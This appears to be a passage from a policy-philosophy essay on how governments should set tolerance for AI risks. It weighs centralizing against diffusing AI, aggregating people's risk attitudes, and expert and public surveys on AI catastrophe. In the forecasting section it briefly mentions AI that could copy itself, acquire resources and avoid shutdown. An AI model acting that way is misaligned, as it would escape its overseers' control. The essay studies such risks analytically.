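Suppose a new drug has a 90% chance of saving 1,000 lives a year and a 10% chance of killing 2,000 people a year, and another year of trials would settle which it does. Approving the drug now, and withdrawing it after a year if it is harmful, would save an expected 0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 2,000 = 700 more lives in that year than waiting. To justify waiting, the regulator would have to count a death caused by the drug as more than 4.5 times as bad as a death the drug would have prevented.

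The law can strengthen this preference for delay. Ritov and Baron note that American courts held manufacturers liable for harm from their products but not for choosing not to make a useful one. In 1987, the only American maker of the combined vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus set aside 70% of the vaccine's price to cover lawsuits, although whooping cough alone had once harmed far more infants than the vaccine did.

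Safety standards can have a similar gap. Ziosi and colleagues note that the general international standard for risk management covers missed opportunities as well as harms, while the guide for safety standards defines risk only as the probability and severity of harm. They prioritize the narrower definition, which suits their focus on safety. But a government that relied only on that definition to decide whether to release a model would count the victims of misuse but not the patients who died waiting for a treatment.

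The comparison with drugs is imperfect. A drug mostly endangers the people who take it, and they can usually refuse. An engineered pandemic would also kill people who never used AI, so caution is more justified in releasing a model than in approving a drug with the same expected benefits.

### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord count a preference for the status quo as a bias only if it is irrational, and they propose a test for telling bias from good reasons. They devised it for arguments about enhancing human intelligence, but it applies to any quantity that can go up or down. Someone who thinks that increasing the quantity would be bad should consider whether decreasing it would be bad too. If she thinks it would, she should explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side. If she can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

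In the two-risk model, someone who opposes both slightly more and slightly less centralization has to believe that c, the degree of centralization, is already close to its best value. If the risks are quadratic in c and the disasters are equally bad, that person is right if c is now near 0.5 and wrong if it is 0.2. If the risks are linear in c and one disaster is worse than the other, that person can't be right, because a move in one direction always helps.

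Rejecting both extremes is much easier to defend. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that their test is less decisive for very large changes, since a wide range is more likely to contain the best value. If each risk grows as a square and the two disasters are equally bad, either extreme has twice the expected loss of the midpoint. That is a good reason to prefer the middle, and it is unrelated to the status quo.

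One possible answer to the test is that the present level has had time to adapt to its environment. Bostrom and Ord accept this answer for the size of the human heart but not for our taste for sugar, which suited ancestors who rarely had enough to eat. AI policy seems more like the taste for sugar, because even if the present degree of openness suited last year's models, it might not suit models that can do much more damage or good.

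When there are only two policies, an interviewer can ask an adviser whether she would make the same choice if the other policy were already in force. An adviser who follows expected utility would, but one who weights losses twice as heavily as gains would not, and she should be able to explain why.

Bostrom and Ord also propose a double version of the test. They imagine that a poison in the water supply will cause mild brain damage, and that people use a permanent gene therapy to cancel its effect. Years later the poison disappears, so everyone will become more intelligent than before. Hardly anyone would want to add poison to the water to prevent this, which suggests that the extra intelligence is good and that the original opposition to it came from status quo bias.

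An AI version of the test might begin with a chip shortage that threatens to leave the best models in a few hands. The government builds public data centres to keep access as wide as before, so when the shortage ends, access becomes wider than it was before the shortage. People who opposed wider access at the start but would now keep the data centres open should ask whether they had a good reason to oppose it. But a person who fears engineered plagues could consistently want the data centres shut. The test works less well here because people disagree about whether wider access is good, whereas almost nobody wants brain damage.

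Clarke (2016) argues that the reversal test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognize, and that defenders of the status quo have another way to answer it.

### Doing harm and allowing it

Many people think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, so what psychologists call omission bias may sometimes be a correct moral judgment. Most people would condemn a surgeon who killed a healthy patient and used the organs to save five others, but they would think it much less bad to let one patient die in order to treat five.

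Ritov and Baron accept that the distinction between acts and omissions is usually a good guide, because people who act harmfully tend to know more about what they are doing and to have worse intentions than people who fail to help. They deny that it matters when someone knowingly chooses between acting and not acting. If a decision-maker can either kill 5 people or let 10 die, and chance picks the victims from the same population, everyone is safer if she kills the 5, so everyone has reason to want her to act. They think appealing to intuitions about particular cases begs the question, because the dispute is about whether those intuitions are reliable.

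Their argument is strong for the vaccine, which improves every child's chance of survival, but it doesn't apply to the surgeon, whose healthy patient gains nothing. AI policy falls somewhere in between. In Bostrom's surgery comparison, an old person may have good reason to accept a risk that a young person should refuse, so releasing a dangerous model could expose some people to risk mainly for the benefit of others.

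Someone who accepts the moral distinction still has to work out which harms a government does and which it allows. If a terrorist uses a published model to make a plague, the terrorist does the killing and the government at most allows it. If the government centralizes AI and then becomes a tyranny, it does the harm itself. A person who therefore doubled the loss assigned to tyranny would favour diffusion by 2.45 units instead of 0.65.

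Lost benefits are harder to classify as harm done or harm allowed. A government that declines to pay for a cure allows people to die, but one that forbids a company to sell a working cure seems closer to someone who holds back a rescuer, which many people would call doing harm. So the distinction between doing and allowing doesn't automatically support restricting AI, though people who invoke it often think of releasing a model as the only action involved.

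### The costs of change and weights that nobody can recall

A person can also prefer an existing policy because changing it would be disruptive. Bostrom and Ord give the example of the metric system, which few people doubt is better but which might not be worth the trouble for the United States to adopt. They warn that such disruption is easy to exaggerate, since a country goes through it once and may enjoy the benefits permanently.

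In the worked example, diffusion leads by 0.65, so a one-time switching burden above 0.65 would justify keeping a centralized system. The second adviser, who puts restricted benefits at 98, prefers centralizing by 0.30, so in her view a burden above 0.30 would justify keeping diffusion. The actual burdens are probably very unequal, since publishing weights takes little more than an upload, while centralizing AI could require new laws, treaties and inspections.

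Nobody can recall published weights, and this is a better reason for caution about open release. In the drug example, approving early was better by 700 lives because the regulator could withdraw a harmful drug after a year. Suppose instead that the drug will affect people for 20 years and the regulator can never withdraw it. Approving it now saves an expected 0.9 × 20,000 − 0.1 × 40,000 = 14,000 lives. Waiting a year for the trial saves an expected 0.9 × 19,000 = 17,100. Waiting is now better by 3,100 lives, even for a regulator who counts every death equally and has no omission bias.

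Restricting AI can also cause irreversible harm. A patient who dies during a delay cannot be brought back, and lasting tyranny is by definition very hard to undo. The loss from publishing a model also depends on what is already public. If anyone can download an equally capable model, keeping a new one secret preserves little control.

An adviser who wants to keep AI restricted could be responding to irreversibility or to loss aversion. Asking what she would recommend if AI were already widely shared might show which, because loss aversion would lead her to favor whichever policy is in force, while the irreversibility of publishing weights is a reason against doing so under either policy.

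## Whose risk tolerance should count

Asking an adviser about her choices reveals only her own risk tolerance. A doctor can treat a cautious patient and a bold one differently, but an AI policy exposes everyone to the same gamble. A government therefore has to combine people's attitudes to risk or override some of them.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi proved the best-known result about combining different people's preferences about risky choices in 1955. It assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities, and it has three premises.

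1. Each person's preferences among gambles obey the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The preferences that the government has on everyone's behalf obey them too.
3. The government prefers one gamble to another if somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the other. If everyone is indifferent, so is the government.

It follows that the government must rank policies by a weighted sum of people's expected utilities:

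W = w₁EU₁ + w₂EU₂ + … + wₙEUₙ

Each weight w is a positive number. In the worked example, suppose half the public shares the first adviser's values and favours diffusing by 0.65, while the other half shares the second adviser's and favours centralizing by 0.30. With equal weights, diffusing leads by an average of 0.175. The government gets the same answer if it first averages the two values for restricted benefits, which gives 97.5, and then calculates each policy's expected utility.

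The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. If people like the second adviser count for more than about 2.2 times as much as the others, centralizing is the better choice. Equal weights make sense only if the gap between 0 and 100 is equally large for everyone, but someone with 60 years left to live may have more to lose than someone with 5.

The assumption that people share the same probabilities also matters. Suppose two political factions each think they have an 80% chance of ending up in control of a central AI project. The faction in control would gain 10 units, and the other would lose 12. Each expects to gain 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 12 = 5.6 units, so both support the project. But together they are certain to lose 2 units, so their agreement is a poor reason for the government to go ahead.

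People who follow Buchak's rule, which adds a weight for risk attitude, don't satisfy the first premise. Mogensen (2024) explains in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* that it then matters whether the government adds up people's welfare before or after it accounts for risk. In an example from the paper's 2022 draft, two people each have a welfare of 5, and a coin toss would give one of them 11 and the other 0. The toss raises total welfare from 10 to 11 however the coin lands. But if both people have the risk function r(p) = p², the toss is worth only 0.25 × 11 = 2.75 to each of them, and both would rather keep their 5. The government then can't both maximize total welfare and respect their unanimous preference. If both people maximized expected utility, the toss would be worth 5.5 to each, and there would be no conflict.

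The conflict arises because one person gains when the other loses, as with a tyrant and his subjects. When everyone shares the same fate and the same utilities, the government can add up risk-weighted utilities without this problem. With the original utilities, risk-neutral people favour diffusing by 0.65 and people with r(p) = p² favour centralizing by 1.53. Diffusing therefore has the higher total only if more than about 70% of the public is risk-neutral.

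### Choosing for strangers

*Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Buchak 2017) proposes a different approach for decisions that affect other people. In one example, an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and the injury is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would greatly relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would leave him in moderate pain from a spasm or mild pain from a pulled muscle. You could reasonably choose either for yourself, but Buchak thinks you should choose ice for him unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely.

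Buchak's Risk Principle generalizes this. It says that when you choose for someone else, you should use their risk attitude if you know it, and otherwise assume the most cautious attitude that is reasonable. Never leaving home for fear of a car accident, for example, would be unreasonably cautious. According to Mogensen, Buchak has suggested that giving the worse half of the outcomes five times as much weight as the better half is close to the limit of what is reasonable. Someone with that attitude would value a coin flip between 0 and 100 at about 17.

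Buchak bases the default on what we can say to people afterwards. If you applied heat and caused someone intense pain, "It might have been a spasm" is a weak excuse. If you applied ice and he missed out on relief, you can give the much better answer that it might have been a pulled muscle. Missed gains still need some justification, so she doesn't go as far as maximin. If the person wanted to take the risk, you can also tell him it was worth it to him.

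She adds that most people's willingness to take a risk shouldn't sway us if a sizeable minority wouldn't take it. This makes her principle much more cautious than adding up utilities. Suppose 90% of the public is risk-neutral and 10% is at Buchak's limit, with r(p) = p^2.58. Each risk-neutral person favours diffusing by 0.65 and each of the others favours centralizing by 2.73, so the weighted sum favours diffusing by 0.9 × 0.65 − 0.1 × 2.73 = 0.31. If 10% is a sizeable minority, Buchak's reasoning favours centralizing.

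Buchak also uses the principle to decide how to share benefits and burdens among people. Harsanyi imagined someone choosing a society from behind a "veil of ignorance", with an equal chance of being anyone in it. If she maximizes expected utility, she will choose the society with the highest average utility. In Buchak's example, one policy gives 20% of people a utility of 1, 50% a utility of 4, 29% a utility of 6 and 1% a utility of 7. Another gives everyone 4. The unequal policy averages 4.01, so Harsanyi's chooser prefers it. If she instead weights probabilities by r(p) = p², its value is only 3.10, and she prefers the equal policy. The philosopher John Rawls, who thought people behind the veil couldn't assign probabilities at all, would also choose the equal policy, because its worst position is better.

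Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, calls Buchak's equal-chance assumption untenable. Nebel, in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that her method leads to choices that violate the unanimous preferences of rational people, and to choices that guarantee a worse distribution.

### When people fear different disasters

In the shoulder case, everyone agrees that intense pain is the worst outcome, so ice is clearly the cautious choice. People disagree about which AI outcome would be worst. The table applies the attitude at Buchak's limit to two people who rank the disasters differently.

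| Utilities | Centralizing | Diffusing | Better policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tyranny 40, catastrophe 0 | 88.90 | 86.16 | Centralizing |
| Tyranny 0, catastrophe 40 | 85.92 | 90.11 | Diffusing |

Both people are as cautious as Buchak thinks reasonable, but they want opposite policies. A reasonable person could reject either policy as too risky, so the government can't find one that nobody could fault.

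Buchak's principle doesn't settle which of the two rankings to use, because she thinks only risk attitudes have a natural default. If you are buying ice cream for an acquaintance and don't know whether he prefers chocolate or vanilla, caution doesn't help you choose. Buchak says knowing what most people prefer could reasonably sway you. A government could follow this advice by asking people how bad each disaster is, then applying a cautious risk attitude to everyone's answers. If it adds up the results, it should centralize as long as fewer than about 39% of people have the second row's values. But the recommendation then depends on how many people hold each set of values as well as on caution, and someone still has to decide how to combine their answers.

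### People who may never exist

Buchak has argued in later work that decisions mainly affecting future people should be very cautious, since nobody knows those people's attitudes. Mogensen objects that the reason for respecting risk attitudes doesn't extend to them:

1. We respect people's risk attitudes so that we don't impose gambles on them that they would refuse for themselves.
2. In the coin-toss case, this means leaving both people with 5, since both prefer it.
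3. In general, then, we should work out what a policy is worth to each person under her own risk attitude, and only then combine the results.
4. To work out what a gamble is worth to someone, we need her level of welfare in every possible outcome. If she is never born in some outcomes, she has no level of welfare there.
5. Choices about the long-run future affect who will be born and how many people there will be, so this method gives no answer for them.

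One could count only the people who will exist whatever happens. Mogensen finds this reasonable, but it makes respect for risk attitudes largely irrelevant to the distant future. One could also assign a welfare of zero to people who are never born. He finds this not credible, and repeats a comparison that likens it to saying that logic has a temperature.

A third repair is to consider each possible population separately, work out what the gamble is worth to its members if they exist, and then apply the risk function again to the results. Mogensen tests this with three equally likely states, in which everyone has the risk function r(p) = p².

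| Person | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Beom-seok | Not born | 0 | 10 |
| Csaba | 0 | 0 | Not born |

Each state has a different population, and their totals are 4, 10 and 10, so the gamble is worth 4 + (2/3)² × 6 = 6.67. Suppose Csaba is also born in state 3, with a welfare of 1. States 2 and 3 then contain the same three people, so the method merges them. Afryea and Beom-seok each have an even chance of 10 or 0, which is worth 2.5, and Csaba's even chance of 1 or 0 is worth 0.25. The merged states are worth 5.25, and the whole gamble is worth 4 + (2/3)² × 1.25 = 4.56. Adding a life worth living has made the gamble much worse under this method, although nobody else's life has changed.

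A government can avoid all this by adding up welfare within each outcome first, as Pettigrew does in his argument about hastening extinction. But it would then toss the coin against both people's wishes, so Mogensen thinks it can't defend this method as respecting their risk attitudes. Pettigrew replied that we need to justify only our choice of risk function to the people affected, because moral theory and evidence may settle the utilities and probabilities. Mogensen answers that this would hardly satisfy two people who both wanted something else. He seems right about the coin toss, but there may be another reason to be cautious on behalf of future people.

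The objection is weaker for people alive today, who exist under either AI policy. A government could use their risk attitudes to judge what may happen to them, and count the interests of later generations when deciding how bad extinction or a long tyranny would be.

### Consent and fair shares of risk

Asking for consent doesn't avoid the need to combine people's attitudes to risk, as Hansson (2004) explains in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*. If everyone could veto the risks that others impose, you could stop me from driving and I could stop you from heating your house with coal. In AI policy, people who fear plagues would veto diffusion and people who fear dictators would veto centralization. Hypothetical consent, meaning what people would agree to in some ideal situation, doesn't help either, because nobody has shown that people with different rules for handling risk would agree.

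Hansson starts instead from a right not to have others expose us to risk, and asks when something can override it. Standard risk analysis allows a risk if the total benefits outweigh it, but he thinks this ignores who bears the risk. He imagines a factory that can stop a gas leak by sending in a repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying. The alternative is to release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of death. Sending the repairman causes 0.9 expected deaths instead of 10, yet a rational person might refuse to send him because it is unfair to him.

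At the other extreme, one could forbid any risk that doesn't benefit the person who bears it. That would stop nearly all traffic, since a stranger's driving rarely helps me. Hansson therefore looks at whole systems of risks. For example, you and I accept the danger from each other's cars, or each of us lives near a factory that makes products the other uses. In his final version, a person may be exposed to a risk only as part of an "equitable social system for risk-taking" that works to her advantage. He requires fairness because a system could leave dangerous jobs to a lower class and still make the people in that class slightly better off than they would be outside society.

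Suppose that publishing a model gives each of the world's 8 billion people an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year, but also leads to medicines that save 1 in 1,000 of the billion people who can get them. Publication would cause 800,000 expected deaths and prevent a million, so it passes the standard test, but seven billion people bear the risk without getting the medicines. On Hansson's view, they could reasonably demand access to the medicines or some comparable benefit. The same applies to centralization if a few countries control the project and everyone else has to live with their decisions.

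His rule doesn't settle which of two fair policies to choose, and "equitable" needs a definition. But it lets a government negotiate over how the gains are shared as well as the size of the risk. Someone who would refuse a 5% chance of catastrophe with nothing in return might accept it for a fair share of the gains.

### Who should set the tolerance

Developers now set the tolerance implicitly, although they profit from releases and most of the harm would fall on others. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have better incentives and are ultimately the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds. Developers partly agree that the question isn't theirs alone. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, accepts in its *Issue Brief* that thresholds involve difficult normative trade-offs and should follow a multilateral discussion.

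Whoever decides will have a lot of discretion. *Responsible Scaling*, a review of Anthropic's policy by the think tank IAPS, finds that the literature supports limits between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 billion per year for events that kill at least 1,000 people. Technical expertise alone can't justify choosing one limit from a range that wide.

The argument for regulators over companies is convincing, but it doesn't show that regulators should have priority over legislatures. Regulators may be too cautious because they fear blame, and voters can't easily remove them. It seems better for a legislature to set the tolerance and for a regulator to apply it. Anthropic's draft bill divides the work in a similar way, between the law and a judge. An outside auditor can check a developer's risk estimate, but auditing doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable, and an auditor who quietly adds a safety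 margin is making part of that decision.

Legislatures have weaknesses too. Votes don't measure how strongly people care. If 60% of the public is risk-neutral and 40% has r(p) = p², a majority would vote to diffuse, even though the sum of everyone's risk-weighted utilities favours centralizing. Future generations and foreigners can't vote.

A citizens' assembly, a group of randomly chosen people who hear evidence and deliberate, could help with the first problem. Its organizers could ask members separately about probabilities, how bad each disaster would be and their attitude to risk, which an election can't do. It would be less useful for settling a close vote. If the public favours a policy by 52% to 48%, an assembly of 100 has about a 38% chance of starting its deliberations without a majority for it.

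Only an international body could represent everyone who bears the risk, and most proposals would represent far fewer people. The nine founding members of MacAskill's proposed project have less than a tenth of the world's population. Wider membership would make the project's decisions more legitimate but probably slower, and member governments might not represent their own citizens.

### How each policy changes who decides

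Whoever controls a centralized AI project has power over AI and, in time, perhaps over how much risk everyone else must accept. Suppose the public thinks tyranny and catastrophe are equally bad, with a loss of 100 from each. In the two-risk model with squares, the public should choose c = 0.5, for an expected loss of 5. A project leader who expects to be among the rulers might put the loss from tyranny at only 10 and choose c = 0.91. That choice would raise the public's expected loss, measured by the public's values, to 8.35. A legislature that approves a central project because it considers the risk of tyranny tolerable therefore needs to know who will judge that risk later.

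It could write the limit into law before the project starts and give several independent bodies a veto over changes. It could also make the project's authority expire unless the legislature renews it, so that the monopoly ends by default. These measures work only while the project still obeys the law, which is a reason to set them up early and to count the chance that they fail as part of the risk of tyranny.

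Diffusion has the opposite problem, because one actor can publish a model that everyone else would keep private. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call a version of this the unilateralist's curse. It can happen even when everyone means well and has the same values. With the first adviser's utilities, publishing is worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe is below 5.65%. Suppose the true chance is 7%, and each developer's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. Each developer then has about an 18% chance of wrongly deciding to publish.

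| Rule for publishing | Chance of a mistaken release |
| --- | --- |
| One developer decides | 18% |
| Any of 5 developers can publish | 64% |
| Any of 20 developers can publish | 98% |
| A majority of 5 must agree | 5% |

These figures assume independent errors, so the curse is weaker if developers rely on the same tests. Differences in risk tolerance make it worse, since the developer most willing to take risks may publish even when all the estimates agree.

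Giving everyone a veto would cause the opposite mistake. If the true chance were 4.3%, publishing would be the better choice, but there would be a 64% chance that at least one of five developers wrongly blocked it. Majority approval avoids both problems fairly well, and it doesn't require a single project. Many developers could keep building and selling models while a shared body voted on whether to publish the weights of the most dangerous ones. If only developers had votes, though, they would still be choosing the risk for everyone else, so the public would need seats on that body.

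## Evidence on what people disagree about

If a body voting on AI releases were split, its members would want to know whether they disagreed about the chance of catastrophe or about how much risk to accept. Studies of disagreement about AI risk have found enormous differences in the probabilities people assign to catastrophe. They provide much less evidence about values, such as how much risk people would accept, mostly because the researchers didn't ask about them.

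### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the most intensive study. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023 as an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The Institute's 2022 tournament had found a similar split.

The Institute recruited 11 sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, nine of them forecasters with strong records. It also recruited 11 concerned participants, mostly AI safety researchers, whom it expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups read background material and argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a call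 with someone from the other group, and the two tried to summarize each other's views.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or world GDP below $1 trillion for at least a million years.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
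| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| People misuse AI and well-being falls very low, by 2100 | 4% | 2% |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public had reacted to recent AI progress, so the sceptics' arguments contributed little even to this small convergence. Misunderstanding probably didn't cause the remaining disagreement, because each group could summarize the other's case well.

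The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for "cruxes", meaning questions with an answer by 2030 that would change people's forecasts for 2100. The one that would bring the groups closest together was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. One concerned participant gave this a 55% chance, and would raise their forecast from 30% to 35% if it happened or lower it to 24% if it didn't. One sceptic gave it a 1% chance, and would raise their forecast only from 1.1% to 1.3% if it happened. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would shrink the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by about 5%.

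The answers to other questions would widen the gap. The concerned group would be much less worried if well-known alignment researchers halved their own estimates of the danger, but the median sceptic wouldn't change her forecast. Both groups expected to learn most from whether people like themselves changed their minds.

Timing explains more of the disagreement than any of the cruxes. Both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would beat humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. This is why their forecasts for the next 1,000 years are so much closer. How much the difference in timing matters depends partly on a value judgment about how much to discount future harm. At a discount rate of 1% a year, harm in 2450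 counts less than 2% as much as the same harm in 2045. With no discounting, it counts the same, and the two groups have similar reasons to worry.

### What the collaboration leaves out

The forecasts do not measure how bad participants thought each outcome was or how much risk they would accept. Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to broader worldviews. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven others extinct. These disagreements are mostly about what counts as good evidence, though Rosenberg and colleagues leave open whether motives unrelated to evidence also play a part.

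A few sceptics mentioned their tolerance for risk in passing. One said a 1% risk is high. Another thought a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should get the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were far too high. Someone with that view could accept the sceptics' forecasts and still want the same restrictions as a person with the concerned group's forecasts.

The Institute also chose participants because their probabilities differed, which guaranteed a large gap, so its results can't show how much of the wider dispute is about probability. To measure that, researchers would have to recruit people who favour opposite policies and then compare their probabilities.

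The definition of existential catastrophe excludes a dictatorship with a large population and a healthy economy, however long it lasts. The closest outcome in the forecasts is probably a severe fall in well-being caused by people misusing AI. The group sceptical about extinction was slightly more pessimistic about this outcome than the concerned group.

The gap in probabilities is large enough to determine policy. In the worked example, each percentage point of catastrophe risk under diffusion changes the comparison by one unit. If the groups' final forecasts applied to diffusion, the difference between them would change it by about 20 units. But differences in values can have nearly as large an effect. When restriction removed half of AI's extra growth, changing γ from 1.01 to 3 in Jones's formula raised the utility of restricted benefits from 82.8 to 99.6, which changes the same comparison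 by about 16 units.

### Newer expert panels

The collaboration took place just after the release of GPT-4. Its peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), is more recent, but the forecasts are from 2023 and shouldn't be read as current opinion.

More recent surveys still find wide differences. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a median estimate of between 40% and 60% for the chance that AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The audience chose to attend, so their answers are weak evidence of what the general public thinks.

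*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried, which may explain such gaps. Ignorance could make people complacent, but worried people also have more reason to read about safety. The 2023 sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and hardly changed their views, which is some evidence that more reading would not resolve the disagreement.

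A much larger panel considered both of the fears in the worked example. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's reasoning and then revise their answers. The study had three rounds in late 2025, and its 272 participants assessed 24 risks, looking five years ahead. A "catastrophic" result meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a comparable scale, such as a global collapse of democracy.

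| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with no new mitigation (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |

On average, experts thought dangerous capabilities and power centralization were about equally likely to end in catastrophe. These figures can't serve as the chances of mass death and lasting tyranny in the worked example, because the study's definition of power centralization concerns powerful groups taking an unfair share of AI's benefits. A large financial loss could therefore count as a catastrophe without any tyrant. Because "pragmatic mitigation" meant whatever cost-effective measures each expert had in mind, the results also can't show whether centralizing AI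 would reduce one danger and increase the other. As averages, they give little information about how far individual experts disagreed.

The scale contains value judgments. If a million deaths are as bad as a loss of $100 billion, each life is worth $100,000, a hundredth of the $10 million that American policymakers use. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds might not be equivalent, and that permanent authoritarian rule might belong with 100 million deaths instead of one million. Moving it up would change the results even if nobody changed a forecast.

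The experts rated harms, vulnerability and responsibility, but the study didn't measure how much risk they would accept. Saeri and colleagues say that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk-management frameworks, but that judgment is based on the standards of other industries, not on the panel's answers.

When the experts picked their three greatest concerns, 23.5% chose power centralization and 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities, the reverse of their order in the table. Overreliance on AI ranked 8th among their concerns but 20th for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks may have come to mind more easily, or that the scale missed something experts cared about. The comparison is also uneven, because experts rated severity only in their own fields but chose their concerns from the whole list.

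### Arguments on a podcast

Researchers can also look for values in what people have already said in public. In *Why They Disagree* (December 2025, revised September 2026), three business-school researchers analysed episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models separately broke each guest's arguments about AI into conclusions and premises, and a third model combined their results. Each premise was a definition, a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim or an evaluation (a claim about what is desirable).

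The models then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from other speakers. They found that the two conclusions contradicted each other in 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs about existential risk. They listed the conflicting premises in each pair and picked out the "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled everything else.

In arguments about existential risk, 40.1% of the root disagreements were about causal claims, 25.7% about forecasts, 19.0% about current facts and 11.1% about evaluations. Evaluations made up 16.6% of the premises speakers used, so they caused fewer disagreements than their frequency would suggest. In arguments about whether AI companions are good for people, about a third of the disagreements concerned values, although that sample was small.

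This is reasonable evidence that podcast guests who argue about extinction mostly argue about what will happen. But many of their conclusions are about how dangerous AI is, so we would expect forecasts and causal claims to dominate. Values may matter more when the conclusion is about what to do. For example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs, but two of their four root disagreements are about values. One is whether a change that benefits people on average still calls for urgent government action.

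The method also doesn't measure risk tolerance. If the first two advisers in the worked example went on the podcast, both would say that mass death is terrible and that restricting AI means losing some of its benefits. The models would probably record no disagreement about values, although the one-point difference in how the advisers value restricted benefits leads them to opposite policies.

The researchers anticipate the objection that speakers leave their values unstated. They reply that the models also extract implicit premises, which made up 42.5% of all evaluations. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments, found no invented content, and had no reservations about 196 of them. This supports the extraction, but a reviewer can't check how much weight a speaker gives to a bad outcome if the speaker never reveals it. The researchers also reply that the 2023 collaboration,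 too, found no moral conflict behind the disagreement, even though months of contact could have revealed hidden values. This support is weaker than it seems, because the Institute selected people by their probabilities and asked them for forecasts.

The researchers also warn that disagreements about forecasts could become conflicts over identity and values. If so, the share of the dispute that comes from values may grow, and a result from 2018–2026 may no longer hold.

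### Surveys of the public

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) says that AI researchers can discuss a 10% chance of doom to express great uncertainty, while almost nobody would accept that risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. The comparison is plausible, but it is the article's observation, not a survey result.

The nearest survey evidence is a 2025 survey of 933 Australians, 94% of whom expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, according to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026). The university puts deaths on commercial flights at about 150 a year. For AI to cause no more than 150 expected deaths a year, the yearly chance that it kills everyone would have to be below about 1 in 53 million. The 2023 sceptics' forecast of 0.12% by 2100 averages about 1 in 64,000 a year, so if the public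 really requires AI to be as safe as flying, even the risk the sceptics forecast is more than 800 times the limit.

People who expect a high standard would not necessarily refuse anything below it, and they might accept more risk if the question listed the medicines they would lose. Noetel (2026) reports that nine in ten respondents said safeguards such as mandatory testing and independent audits would increase their trust in AI. Many of them may therefore care about who checks the risk as well as how large it is.

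Most other surveys combine probability and value in one answer. The Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) asked Australians whether AI's potential benefits to society outweigh its potential risks or the reverse. In 2026, 34% said the benefits were greater and 64% said the risks were, compared with 45% and 52% in 2024. Someone could have switched to saying the risks were greater because she now thinks disasters are more likely, or because she cares less about the benefits.

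*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered American voters in late May and early June 2026. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely and didn't name AI. The "don't care" in the title is too strong, because some of these voters may expect extinction in the distant future or think that politicians can't prevent it. But the result shows that one can't infer what people want a government to do from their forecasts alone.

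No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked people what chance of an AI catastrophe they would accept, or whether they prefer open or restricted models. Minderoo's *AI attitudes report February 2026* (2026) comes closest to asking about centralization and diffusion, but it asked about strict rules, which aren't the same as centralization. When Australians had to choose between minimal and strict rules for AI, 69% chose strict ones, although a balanced approach was the most popular when it was available.

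### An experiment with fixed probabilities

In these studies, people's probability estimates differ by factors of 100 or more. But none of the studies measured risk tolerance or held probabilities fixed while varying values, so we can't conclude from them that values are unimportant.

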